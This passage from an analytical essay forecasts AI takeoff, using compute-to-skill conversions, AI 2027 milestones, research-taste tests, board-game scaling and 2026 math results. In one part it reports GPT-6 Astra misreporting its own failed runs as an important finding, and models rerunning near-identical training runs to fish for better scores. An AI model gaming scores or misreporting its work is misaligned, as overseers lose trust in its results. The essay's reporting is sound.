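- The first superhuman coder might already be a SAR (15%). People are bad at guessing which skills AI will find hard, and research taste might turn out to come with the rest.
- It might only need new training tasks that are no more expensive than the old ones (25%). Humans would take about two years to build them.
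- The new tasks might need much more compute, for example because they consist of long projects by teams of agents (30%). Better algorithms would have to make up for the missing hardware, which would take about five years.
- It might need a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from far less data (30%). That would also take about five years. The guess is based on how quickly researchers overcame similar obstacles in game-playing AI over the past decade.

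The second step follows from a formula. As we saw earlier, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes ten years of research to automate a median researcher. Let m be the further years needed to match the best one. They also assume that every doubling of total research adds the same amount of skill, measured in logarithms. Crossing one gap multiplies total research by (10 + m)/10, so crossing two more multiplies it by the square of that:

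years from SAR to SIAR = (10 + m) × [((10 + m)/10)² − 1]

The median estimate for m is five, which gives 15 × 1.25, or about 19 years. The 80% range for m is 1 to 25, and putting those values into the formula gives 2.3 and 394 years, almost exactly the published range. The whole estimate therefore comes from one guess about how long it takes to get from a median researcher to the best one.

For the third step, they used the distance from SAR to SIAR as a unit. Moving the comparison from one company to the whole field takes a bit less than one unit. Becoming equally good at everything else takes about half a unit, because they expect much of the skill to transfer. They raised the total to 1.5 units, with an 80% range of 0.3 to 7.5. The median inputs give about 80 years, while the simulation with randomly drawn inputs gives a median of 95.

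The million-year figure is easy to reproduce. If m is 25, each unit multiplies total research by about 12, and three units multiply it by more than 1,800. Researchers who have already done over 400 years of work therefore need most of a million more years. The result is this large because the formula compounds the inputs, neither of which is especially extreme.

That figure counts years of work at human speed, not calendar years. AI 2027 assumes that AI speeds up research by a factor that rises from 5 at the first milestone to 2,000 at the last, which shortens the three medians to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 calendar years. But even at 2,000 times human speed, a million years of work would take 500 years. In simulations with times that long, software progress has effectively stalled and reaching ASI requires more hardware. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high, though they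 consider it conceivable that progress would slow dramatically if compute did not increase.

The mean is useless for a distribution like this, because a 10% chance of at least a million years makes it at least 100,000 years regardless of the other 90% of cases. It makes more sense to state the probability of a stall separately and give a median for the remaining cases. The upper end also depends heavily on who is forecasting. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch put the step from SAR to SIAR at 11.5 years, fairly close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but their range ended at 27 years, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's ended at 380.

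Forethought, whose forecast relies more on measured returns to software research, puts the chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median at about 20%. On AXRP, Lifland called the human-only years the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask about them. Kokotajlo had ideas about some of the steps, and Lifland extrapolated from those to the rest. No company will have its staff work on the same chips for 95 years, so no evidence could correct the estimate directly.

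### Research taste instead of human years

The December model replaces these guesses with a feedback loop. It concentrates on research taste because a company with unlimited coding labour could test any idea immediately but would soon run out of compute for experiments. Better taste would let the company get more out of the same compute.

In a simplified version of the loop, with no extra hardware or coding labour, there are two important numbers. To raise software efficiency by one OOM, the company has to increase its accumulated research by β OOMs. That improvement in software then makes the AI's taste m OOMs more valuable. If m is greater than β, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, a situation that Kokotajlo and Lifland call a taste-only singularity. The time for each doubling, relative to the last, is:

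2^(β/m − 1)

Lifland's central values in December 2025 were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m. With these values, each doubling took about 20% longer than the last, so taste alone did not cause an explosion. The inputs were so uncertain that the doublings got faster in 38% of simulations.

The model gets m from two other estimates. The first, which comes mostly from surveys, is how much more the best human researchers get out of an experiment than the median researcher. The second is the research-taste slope, or how quickly AI moves through the human range. Lifland and colleagues estimated the slope from how quickly AI has crossed the human range in other fields. Greenblatt used the same kind of evidence for SDs per OOM, so the two methods are not really independent.

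Lifland's slope was 2.1 until August 2026, but its unit does not appear to be SDs per OOM of effective compute. The model assumes that a researcher 3.1 SDs above the median gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment, so one SD of taste is worth 0.183 OOMs. At 2.1 SDs per OOM of effective compute, m would be 2.1 × 0.183, or 0.38. That is greater than β, so the central case would have been a taste-only singularity, which it wasn't. The published value of m implies 0.248 ÷ 0.183, or 1.35 SDs per OOM, which is close to Greenblatt's 1.2.

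The most likely explanation is that the slope is in SDs per year of progress. The two figures then agree if a year of progress adds 1.55 OOMs of effective compute. That is plausible, because the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29 months and equals about four OOMs in the model, or 1.65 a year. The conversion assumes that Lifland was already using 2.1 when the December figures came out.

### The evaluation that raised the slope

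In August 2026, Lifland raised the slope from 2.1 to 2.3. Brendan Halstead, setting values for the model for the first time, chose 2.69. Kokotajlo stayed at 3. Lifland and Halstead were responding to early results from a new test of research taste, published in full that October as *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026).

The test has eight research problems, such as choosing training text or fine-tuning a model. The AI being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts worked under the same rules, and their best attempt at each problem became the standard. If the AI reaches that standard with half the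 compute, its taste is twice as good.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 times the human standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' result had doubled every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. At 0.183 OOMs per SD, one doubling is about 1.6 SDs, so the older pace is 1.4 SDs a year and the newer one is 6.6. If 2026 contained about two years of ordinary progress, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests, the newer pace is about 3.3 SDs per year of ordinary progress. That is a little above Kokotajlo's slope, while the older pace is well below Lifland's.

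When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and there are good reasons for caution. They chose problems with quick feedback and clear scores, which AI usually learns first, and the test leaves out choosing which problem to work on. The acceleration also appears only in the compute that models need to match the experts. The models' final scores, regardless of compute, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

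In contrast, another change in August made the modeled takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The model now includes the time the leading company needs to retrain its AI. The change affects when each milestone arrives, but not how many OOMs away it is.

### What each milestone costs

Combining Greenblatt's SDs with Kokotajlo and Lifland's definitions gives an estimate of how many OOMs each milestone takes. The combination does not come from either source, and it is only as good as the guesses behind it. The OOMs are counted from full automation of AI research, when the AI is half an SD below the best human in AI research and one SD below in other fields. The table uses Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM and the two ends of the 0.7 to 1.5 range from the previous section.

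| Milestone | Distance (SDs) | OOMs at 1.2 SDs each | OOMs at 0.7 | OOMs at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| TED-AI | 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| SIAR | 0.5 + (2 × 3) = 6.5 | 5.4 | 9.3 | 4.3 |
| ASI | 1 + (2 × 5) = 11 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 7.3 |

At the central rate, a million-fold gain in effective compute passes SIAR by about half an OOM and covers roughly two thirds of the distance to ASI. At 0.7 SDs per OOM it reaches neither milestone, and at 1.5 it passes SIAR but not ASI. Using the SAT-based group of 50 million instead of a profession of two million would raise the gain needed for ASI from 9.2 OOMs to 10.

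The table is roughly consistent with the estimate of 19 human-only years for the step from SAR to SIAR. That step is six SDs, or five OOMs, which would take a little over four years of overall progress at Greenblatt's rate of 15-fold a year. If software supplied 40 to 50% of that progress, humans would need eight to ten years to take the step with software alone. They would need longer if the company stopped hiring, which would bring the total closer to 19 years.

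The research-taste slopes give lower costs:

| Slope | SDs per OOM | SIAR (OOMs) | ASI (OOMs) | SIAR (years of progress) | ASI (years of progress) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (Lifland) | 1.5 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 2.69 (Halstead) | 1.7 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 3 (Kokotajlo) | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

Six OOMs would now pass SIAR comfortably in every row and reach ASI with Kokotajlo's slope. If the slopes were instead in SDs per OOM, the last two columns would show the number of OOMs needed, and six OOMs would pass ASI in every row.

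The same thing happens if a forecaster matches the two sources by years instead of OOMs. Greenblatt's million-fold gain equals about five years of progress, which is enough for ASI at any of these slopes. The discrepancy arises because Greenblatt counts about 1.2 OOMs per year of progress, whereas the slopes seem to imply 1.55. Anyone who takes the size of an explosion from one source and the slope from another should first check how many OOMs a recent year represents in each.

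The exam and contest results in the previous section support at most about one SD per OOM, while the latest results from the research-taste test support more than two. That test is closer to the skill in question, but it covers less than a year of fast progress on eight small problems. Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs per OOM remains a sensible central estimate for now. Six OOMs would likely lead to SIAR, and ASI is a real possibility.

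### Checking the lower milestones

A company could test whether it has reached the first two milestones by taking the AI away from some teams and the human coders away from others, then comparing how much they get done. Milestones also make disagreements easier to find. Two forecasters who both expect six OOMs may discover that one expects a SIAR and the other an ASI.

How close current models seem to SAR depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5's result of 2.3 times the expert standard is worth about two SDs of taste in the December model. The standard was the best of about three experts, who would typically be nearly one SD above the average expert. That would put Claude Opus 5.5 about 2.8 SDs above the average expert. If these experts were typical of an AI company's researchers, this is close to the 3.1 SDs that a SAR needs.

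Other tests place AI much lower. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) asked two models to invent a training method to rival a recent human method they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Anthropic tested whether models judge proposals for safety research as experienced researchers do. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models chose broad directions similar to the scientists' but did far worse on concrete approaches.

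These tests measure different parts of the job, so they don't contradict each other. Models now seem very good at improving a score through a series of quick experiments but much weaker at finding a new idea or deciding what is worth doing, and a SAR has to do the whole job.

### Extrapolating to the upper milestones

SIAR and ASI depend on multiplying a gap between humans, and that gap is uncertain. For the April forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster their companies would progress if everyone were as good as the best. They then assumed that skill keeps improving in the same way for two more gaps. They reason that research taste shows no sign of levelling off among the best humans, and that it would be a coincidence if the limit were exactly at the best person alive today.

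That is a good argument for expecting some room above the best human, but it doesn't show how much. Kokotajlo and Lifland also suggest that the best researcher from a thousand or a million Earths might have about ten times better taste than anyone today, which they loosely equate with a SIAR. With two million AI researchers on each Earth, that person would be six to seven SDs above the median, whereas a SIAR as defined is 11 SDs above it in Greenblatt's units. If six to seven SDs were right, a SIAR would require only 1.3 to 2.2 OOMs instead of 5.4. Both descriptions could be true only if exceptional research skill is much more common than a normal distribution predicts.

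A forecaster could avoid these milestones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out research taste as a separate skill, and most of its simulations still produce a 1,000-fold to 10-million-fold rise in AI efficiency by 2035. A simpler model relies on fewer guesses, but the forecaster still has to translate the resulting multiplier into capability.

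Estimating the compute needed for ASI requires one more assumption, that skill in AI research transfers to everything else. The 9.2 OOMs in the table are based on the assumption that the AI starts only half an SD further behind in other fields and then improves equally fast in all of them. AI 2027 is less optimistic and adds half the distance from SAR to SIAR just to account for this transfer. Applying its full 1.5 units to Greenblatt's SDs raises the compute needed for ASI to about 13 OOMs. The AI Futures Project describes its translation from research skill to general ability as very rough.

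A little evidence comes from outside AI research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Both the skill at designing experiments and the weakness at deciding what to study seem to carry over from AI research to political science. A company could train its AI to improve a score on thousands of machine-learning problems in a day, but doing the same for political science, medicine or diplomacy would be much harder because useful feedback in those fields can take years.

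The higher requirements matter because software progress may have limits, which Forethought puts 6 to 16 OOMs above the first fully automated research system. A SIAR at 5.4 OOMs is below even the lowest estimate, so software progress could reach it. But if the limit is near the bottom of the range, software research alone could not produce an ASI at 9 or 13 OOMs, and the company would have to wait for more chips.

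## Check the estimate in fields where AI has passed the experts

The estimate of 0.7 to 1.5 SDs per OOM comes mostly from exams and contests designed for people. We can check whether it holds beyond the best humans by looking at fields where AI has already passed them. Board games have the best measurements, and mathematics has the most striking recent results.

### AlphaGo Zero

Go and chess players often state their strength as an Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win:

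share of games won = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the stronger player's lead in points. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so the stronger player should win about 91% of the games. Another 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, which gives 99%. The ratings can extend past the best human because programs can play each other. The scale assumes that a player who usually beats the second-best will also beat the third-best, which isn't true of games like rock-paper-scissors.

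AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned Go only by playing itself. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates from a chart that one version rose from about 2400 Elo to 4000 between hours 15 and 40 of training. He puts 2400 at roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human and 4000 somewhat above the best. By the Elo formula, the hour-40 version would lose about one game in 10,000 to the hour-15 version.

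Forty hours of training uses 2.7 times as much compute as 15 hours, or 0.43 OOMs more. Greenblatt estimates the improvement at about 1.9 SDs in a field of 100,000 to a million players. That works out to a little over four SDs per OOM, several times the rate for language models.

Greenblatt thinks this is too high for several reasons. Comparing two points in the same training run can mislead, because developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model as training goes on, which can produce a late jump in performance. The model may also be the wrong size for the compute used so far. The final version of AlphaGo Zero was larger and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same two ratings. Greenblatt also suspects that the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, moved through the human range much more slowly.

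AlphaGo Zero also searches through possible continuations before each move. Greenblatt thinks that without this search, the gain might be closer to one SD per OOM than to his overall estimate of two to four.

### Better measurements from a simpler game

Greenblatt had no comparison between separate training runs that each used the right model size for their compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made nearly that comparison for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The models and their earlier versions played about 700 million matches, and Jones recorded the best rating any of them reached with each amount of training compute.

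On every size of board, the best rating rose by about 500 points per OOM of compute between random play and perfect play. The training method stayed the same throughout, so this figure measures the gain from compute alone, which is what a forecaster needs.

| Lead in Elo points | Share of games won | Extra training compute in Hex |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 70% | 2-fold |
| 400 | 91% | 6-fold |
| 1,600 | All but 1 in 10,000 | 1,600-fold |
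| 3,000 | All but 1 in 30 million | 1,000,000-fold |

AlphaGo Zero gained its 1,600 points over 0.43 OOMs, a rate of about 3,800 points per OOM and more than seven times the rate in Hex. Jones's data suggest that this is because each training run follows an S-shaped curve, so a single run can climb much faster in the middle than the best rating does across many runs. If Go had the same slope as Hex, 1,600 points would take 3.2 OOMs, and Greenblatt's 1.9 SDs would come to only 0.6 SDs per OOM. That estimate isn't reliable either, because Go is a different game on a much larger board, but it is a good reason not to use AlphaGo Zero to argue for a rate far above one SD per OOM.

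Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that Elo also rises with the logarithm of compute in Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that this is equivalent to saying that playing strength, measured by the odds of winning, scales as a power of compute.

Jones describes a toy model that behaves much the same way. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins two thirds of the time. Perhaps each program in effect has a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the one that finds the better strategy wins. Jones says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

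Search also improves play. In Hex, a program with ten times more training compute needs about 15 times less search to play equally well. One OOM of search therefore adds roughly 425 Elo points, nearly as much as one OOM of training. At this rate, a hundredfold increase in training has the same effect as about 225 times more search. Toby Ord estimated that language models need about 1,000 times more thinking to match the same increase in pre-training, so thinking longer seems to be more effective in Hex.

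These gains end once a program plays perfectly. Jones's Hex program reached that point on the 9×9 board in under three hours on one graphics card. Each step up in board size added about 500 Elo points between random and perfect play and multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Go has far more room for improvement. Greenblatt guesses that a Go program trained today with 10^25 FLOP would be three to eight OOMs of effective compute above the point where AI first beats the best human. At the Hex rate of about 500 Elo points per OOM, that would be a lead of 1,500 to 4,000 points, provided perfect play in Go is that far above human play.

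### Mathematics in 2026

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares past forecasts with what happened. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest set of FrontierMath problems.

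AI systems then began solving problems that no human had solved. In September 2026, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher had expected AI to solve a problem of that kind by about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

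On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists several from theoretical computer science. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Another is that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. A third is a way to multiply whole numbers faster than many had thought possible. A computer has checked some of the proofs, including the one for Unique Games, in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments precisely.

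A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November.

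It is hard to tell how much of this came from better models and how much from more copies working for longer. A company with thousands of copies can try hundreds of problems and may solve some through persistence. The Unique Games proof looks more like the result of a better model. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that it uses a completely new and bizarre construction and that the paper is impossible to read without AI help. But the Riemann proof needed a very good human mathematician as well as AI. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

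### Why mathematics doesn't give a rate

To calculate SDs per OOM, we would need to know how many OOMs separate the models of late 2025 from those behind these proofs. The companies haven't disclosed how much compute they used to train the models or to search for each proof. They may have used thousands of times more compute on the Riemann hypothesis than on a benchmark question.

We would also need a scale of mathematical skill with equal steps, which benchmark scores don't provide. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rise from 40% to 94% equals 15 index points on a benchmark with the slope of ARC-AGI, but 39 on one with the slope of WeirdML. At 15 index points per OOM, the same rise would equal one OOM on the first benchmark and 2.6 on the second.

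Open problems are even harder to put on a scale. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so we can't rank the proof against human ability or say how many extra Earths would have produced a person who could prove it. A list of solved problems also leaves out the failures. A model that solved 372 problems out of 400 is much better than one that solved 372 out of 40,000.

We can only roughly compare the growth in effective compute with the gain in capability over the same period. At the accelerated pace estimated earlier, about 2.35 OOMs a year, effective compute grew by about two OOMs between the end of 2025 and November 2026. In that time, AI went from failing most of FrontierMath to helping prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. If much of that gain came from extra compute used during the search, two OOMs is too low. Even so, the gain is hard to reconcile with progress slowing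 sharply just above the best humans, at least in mathematics.

### The same models on other work

Benchmarks show only a modest gap between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculates a separate version of the index for each subject. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. At 9 to 15 points per OOM, this 6-point gap corresponds to about half an OOM.

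The gap looks much larger when people judge the models on ordinary work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards used for employees. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

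The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

A November follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two have roughly equal ECI scores, so a forecaster who knew only those scores would have expected them to do about equally well.

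The Remote Labor Index (RLI) covers a wider range of work. It measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI notes that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole freelance job.

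AI scores 41.3% on the RLI and 94% on FrontierMath. Its odds of success rose about 27-fold on the RLI in 13 months and about 23-fold on FrontierMath in roughly nine. If odds are a fair way to compare the two, AI started much further behind on freelance work and has since improved almost as quickly. Some of the RLI gain probably isn't real progress, because Epoch AI thinks the first tests understated what the models could do.

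### Cheap and reliable feedback

In both Go and mathematics, a model can quickly find out whether it has succeeded. A Go program learns from the result of every game and can play millions. When a model writes a proof in Lean, a computer can check each step, and persuasive wording won't get a wrong step accepted.

A clear score isn't enough if each attempt is expensive or the result is noisy. In Owen's test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol achieved only 15% of the gain from a human training method, and Fable achieved only 2%. Sol's figure was 35% before an adjustment for how much its method slowed training.

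Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This can't work with a proof checker. A lack of ideas wasn't the only problem, since newer models that had probably seen the human method during training still failed to match it.

Even board games are difficult for AI when it can't practise enough. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test, published in July, in which general models struggled to get better at a complex board game by playing it. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman because its developers could run a huge number of games just to train it at Go, while a general model learning a new game from a few attempts gets far less feedback.

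### Allow for the spread in the conversion

A single figure for how far AI would be beyond the experts therefore averages over very different fields. By the time AI can do all the work of an AI company's researchers, it will probably be far above the best humans in mathematics and still below them in some other subjects. The table illustrates this for six OOMs. The starting points in the first and last rows are invented, and the rates come from the range of 0.7 to 1.5.

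| Type of field | Start, relative to the best human (SDs) | SDs per OOM | After six OOMs (SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, reliable feedback, as in mathematics | +3 | 1.5 | +12 |
| AI research | −0.5 | 1.2 | +6.7 |
| Slow or subjective feedback | −2 | 0.7 | +2.2 |

The three rows average about seven SDs above the best human, close to Greenblatt's six, but they would look quite different in practice. A forecast of superintelligent AI researchers depends on the middle row. The AI Futures Project's definition of artificial superintelligence requires a lead of about ten SDs at virtually all cognitive tasks, so its arrival depends on the bottom row, however far ahead AI is in mathematics.

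## Estimate what the extra skill accomplishes

An AI that is far more skilled than the best human might not get far more done. In noughts and crosses, a careful child already plays perfectly, so extra skill wins no more games against another careful player. Extra skill matters much more in research, but how much depends on the field. AI research has the most usable numbers, though many of them come from asking people to guess.

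### What the best researchers are worth

In the survey behind AI 2027, the median answer was that a company would progress 6.25 times faster if everyone matched its best employee than if everyone matched its median one. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected a factor of four. Research taste, without better engineering, accounted for a factor of about 3.25.

Kokotajlo and Lifland asked only eight people, all friends of theirs, none of whom has seen either kind of company. They also point to the very high pay of top researchers as a sign that skill varies a lot. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that inference. Star researchers at leading companies earn over ten times more than most of their colleagues, and perhaps over a hundred times more than an average postdoc, but a small difference in ability could produce a gap that large.

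Economists call this the superstar effect, which occurs when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly weaker people can't replace that person. Suppose a company can run only ten large experiments at a time. A star learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers won't help much if they all learn from the same two. The star learns from only 1.5 times as many experiments, but the company can sell the resulting model to nearly a billion users.

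Competition between companies raises pay further, because even a slightly better chance of winning the race could be worth a fortune. Top researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and many of them manage teams. Epoch AI concludes that the gap in skill might be much smaller than the gap in pay. The survey is better evidence because it asked about progress directly, although respondents may have had their star colleagues' pay in mind when they answered.

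### Research speed-ups at the four milestones

AI 2027 converts these guesses into a speed-up for each milestone. A speed-up of five means the company's software improves as much in one week as it would in five weeks without help from AI, with the same hardware in both cases.

| Milestone | Speed-up | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | A breakdown of the benefits, which gave 5.8x |
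| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 25x | Two estimates based on surveys, 26x and 24x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | 250x | 25 × 3.25², rounded |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | 2,000x | 250 × 8 |

The first speed-up is small considering that coding becomes about 100 times faster, because experiments still take time to run and humans still choose them. Most of the benefit comes from using the chips better. If code is ready almost immediately, one team can use all the company's chips for a while and then hand them to the next team (a 1.5x to 3x gain). The company can also run smaller experiments and catch bugs before they waste compute.

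For the SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland started with human researchers and changed one thing at a time:

1. Everyone works 30 times faster, which leaves only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. Informal polls suggested to them that this would cut progress per hour of thought to about 22%. The speed-up is 30 × 0.22, or about 7.
2. There are 30 times as many researchers, who can design and monitor the experiments more carefully. This adds a factor of 3.
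3. Everyone is as good as the best. They used 2.5 here, the square root of 6.25, because a real staff is already better than one made up entirely of median researchers.
4. Copies of the same AI share blind spots, which costs them roughly half the gain.

The product is about 26. The other estimate starts from the tenfold software speed-up implied by the survey of five researchers described earlier. Multiplying that by 2.5 gives about 25, or 24 in their simulation. Both estimates include the same factor of 2.5, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. A third method, which extends the breakdown they used for the coder, gave 417. They set this result aside because it felt too high, but doing so also casts some doubt on the 5x.

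Kokotajlo and Lifland count only improvements in taste beyond the SAR, because the company already has plenty of engineering skill by then. A SIAR is two median-to-best gaps above the SAR, and each gap multiplies the speed-up by 3.25, for a total of 10.6, which they round to ten. The result depends heavily on the survey's estimate of that gap. If the best researchers' taste were worth only twice the median, the SIAR's speed-up would be 100x, and if it were worth five times the median, 625x.

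For ASI, they estimated that the AI has to improve by another 1.25 steps of the same size. That would multiply the speed-up by 10^1.25, or about 18, but they used 8 because they expected diminishing returns.

They expect the speed-up to level off, though they don't know where. Their best guess is that choosing better experiments could alone be worth at least 1,000 times more than what the best humans manage. Very large speed-ups are also hard to interpret, because the speed-up is infinite for a discovery that unaided humans would never have made. Any average that includes such a discovery depends on how the forecaster handles these cases.

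### The value of taste beyond the best human

The AI Futures Project's later model replaces the fixed speed-ups with a formula. Research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which the company can run experiments, and taste grows exponentially with skill:

T = M^(s/3.1)

T is the value a researcher gets from each experiment, relative to the median researcher. M is the value of T for a top researcher, who is 3.1 SDs above the median, and s is how many SDs above the median a given researcher is. If M is 3.7, a researcher nine SDs above the median gets about 3.7³, or 50, times the median value from each experiment, because nine SDs is roughly three times 3.1.

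Nine SDs is also roughly where the model puts a SIAR. In August 2026, Lifland raised M from 3.7 to 4 after seeing early results from the test of research taste described earlier. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Halstead chose 4.35, while Kokotajlo was already at 4. The differences look small, but they compound over three gaps:

| Top researcher relative to median (M) | SIAR relative to top researcher | SIAR relative to median |
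|---|---|---|
| 3.25 (AI 2027's survey) | 11x | 34x |
| 3.7 | 14x | 51x |
| 4 | 16x | 64x |
| 4.35 | 19x | 82x |

These figures are slightly higher than the model would produce, because the model also puts an upper limit on taste. The limit hardly matters near the human range, but further up it makes taste grow more slowly than the formula predicts.

A little evidence suggests that the curve is exponential within the human range. The forecasters used survey answers from 12 people to compare the gain in taste per SD between the 90th percentile and the top with the gain per SD between the median and the top. If the curve is exponential, the ratio should be 1. The median ratio was 1.01 if the answers describe a population of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if they describe 100. The forecasters advised treating this result with great caution.

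Nobody has tested the formula at nine standard deviations above the median. One reader who had discussed the model with its makers had no idea whether a researcher that far above the median would find ideas 50 times better. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the model's inputs are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model's forecast of what happens after automation less than its forecast of when automation arrives.

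Another reader argued that taste comes partly from experience with past experiments, and that this experience becomes less useful as research moves into new territory. An AI might start with excellent taste from everything humans have written, then need many new experiments to keep it. If so, a company short of compute would find it harder to improve its AI's taste, whereas the formula assumes that taste rises automatically with general capability.

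### How much faster research gets with each OOM

Tom Davidson combined the AI 2027 survey with Greenblatt's standard deviations and first estimated that ten times more effective compute would make research about 1.5 times faster. A reader noticed that Davidson had used a factor of 2.5, which compares a company staffed entirely by its best researchers with its actual staff. An AI that improves from the median level to the best level replaces a staff of median researchers with a staff of top ones, so the right factor was 6.25. Davidson agreed and raised the estimate to about 2.2 times faster.

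At Greenblatt's rate, each OOM covers 0.4 of the median-to-best gap within a company. Since 6.25^0.4 is 2.1 and 2.5^0.4 is 1.4, both answers are about right. The true figure could be a little higher, because at Greenblatt's rate some of the gain goes to copies and speed.

Davidson's simulation implicitly used a factor of 4 instead of 2.2. Over six OOMs, a factor of 4 compounds to about 4,100 and a factor of 2.2 to about 110. The lower factor also weakens the case for using efficiency gains to train smarter models. Under Forethought's formulas, a doubling of training efficiency used this way is then worth only about 2.2 times as many copies instead of four times as many, which is barely more than the company could get by cutting running costs.

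The newest evidence suggests a larger gain. Jaffe and Sherburn found that an AI's taste doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with about 8 points under Kokotajlo's assumptions. If each OOM adds 9 to 15 points, it would make experiments four to ten times more productive. But this assumes that taste improves as fast in leading companies' research as it did on eight small problems. For now, a multiplier of 2.2 per OOM seems a reasonable central value, with a range of 1.5 to 4.

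Extra skill could also bring higher returns above the human range than within it. A new AI that is smarter than every earlier researcher might quickly find many ideas that were nearly impossible for any of them. Davidson suggests looking for this effect among humans by comparing the best researcher with the tenth-best, since the best also has no equals to compete with for ideas.

### When experiments hold research back

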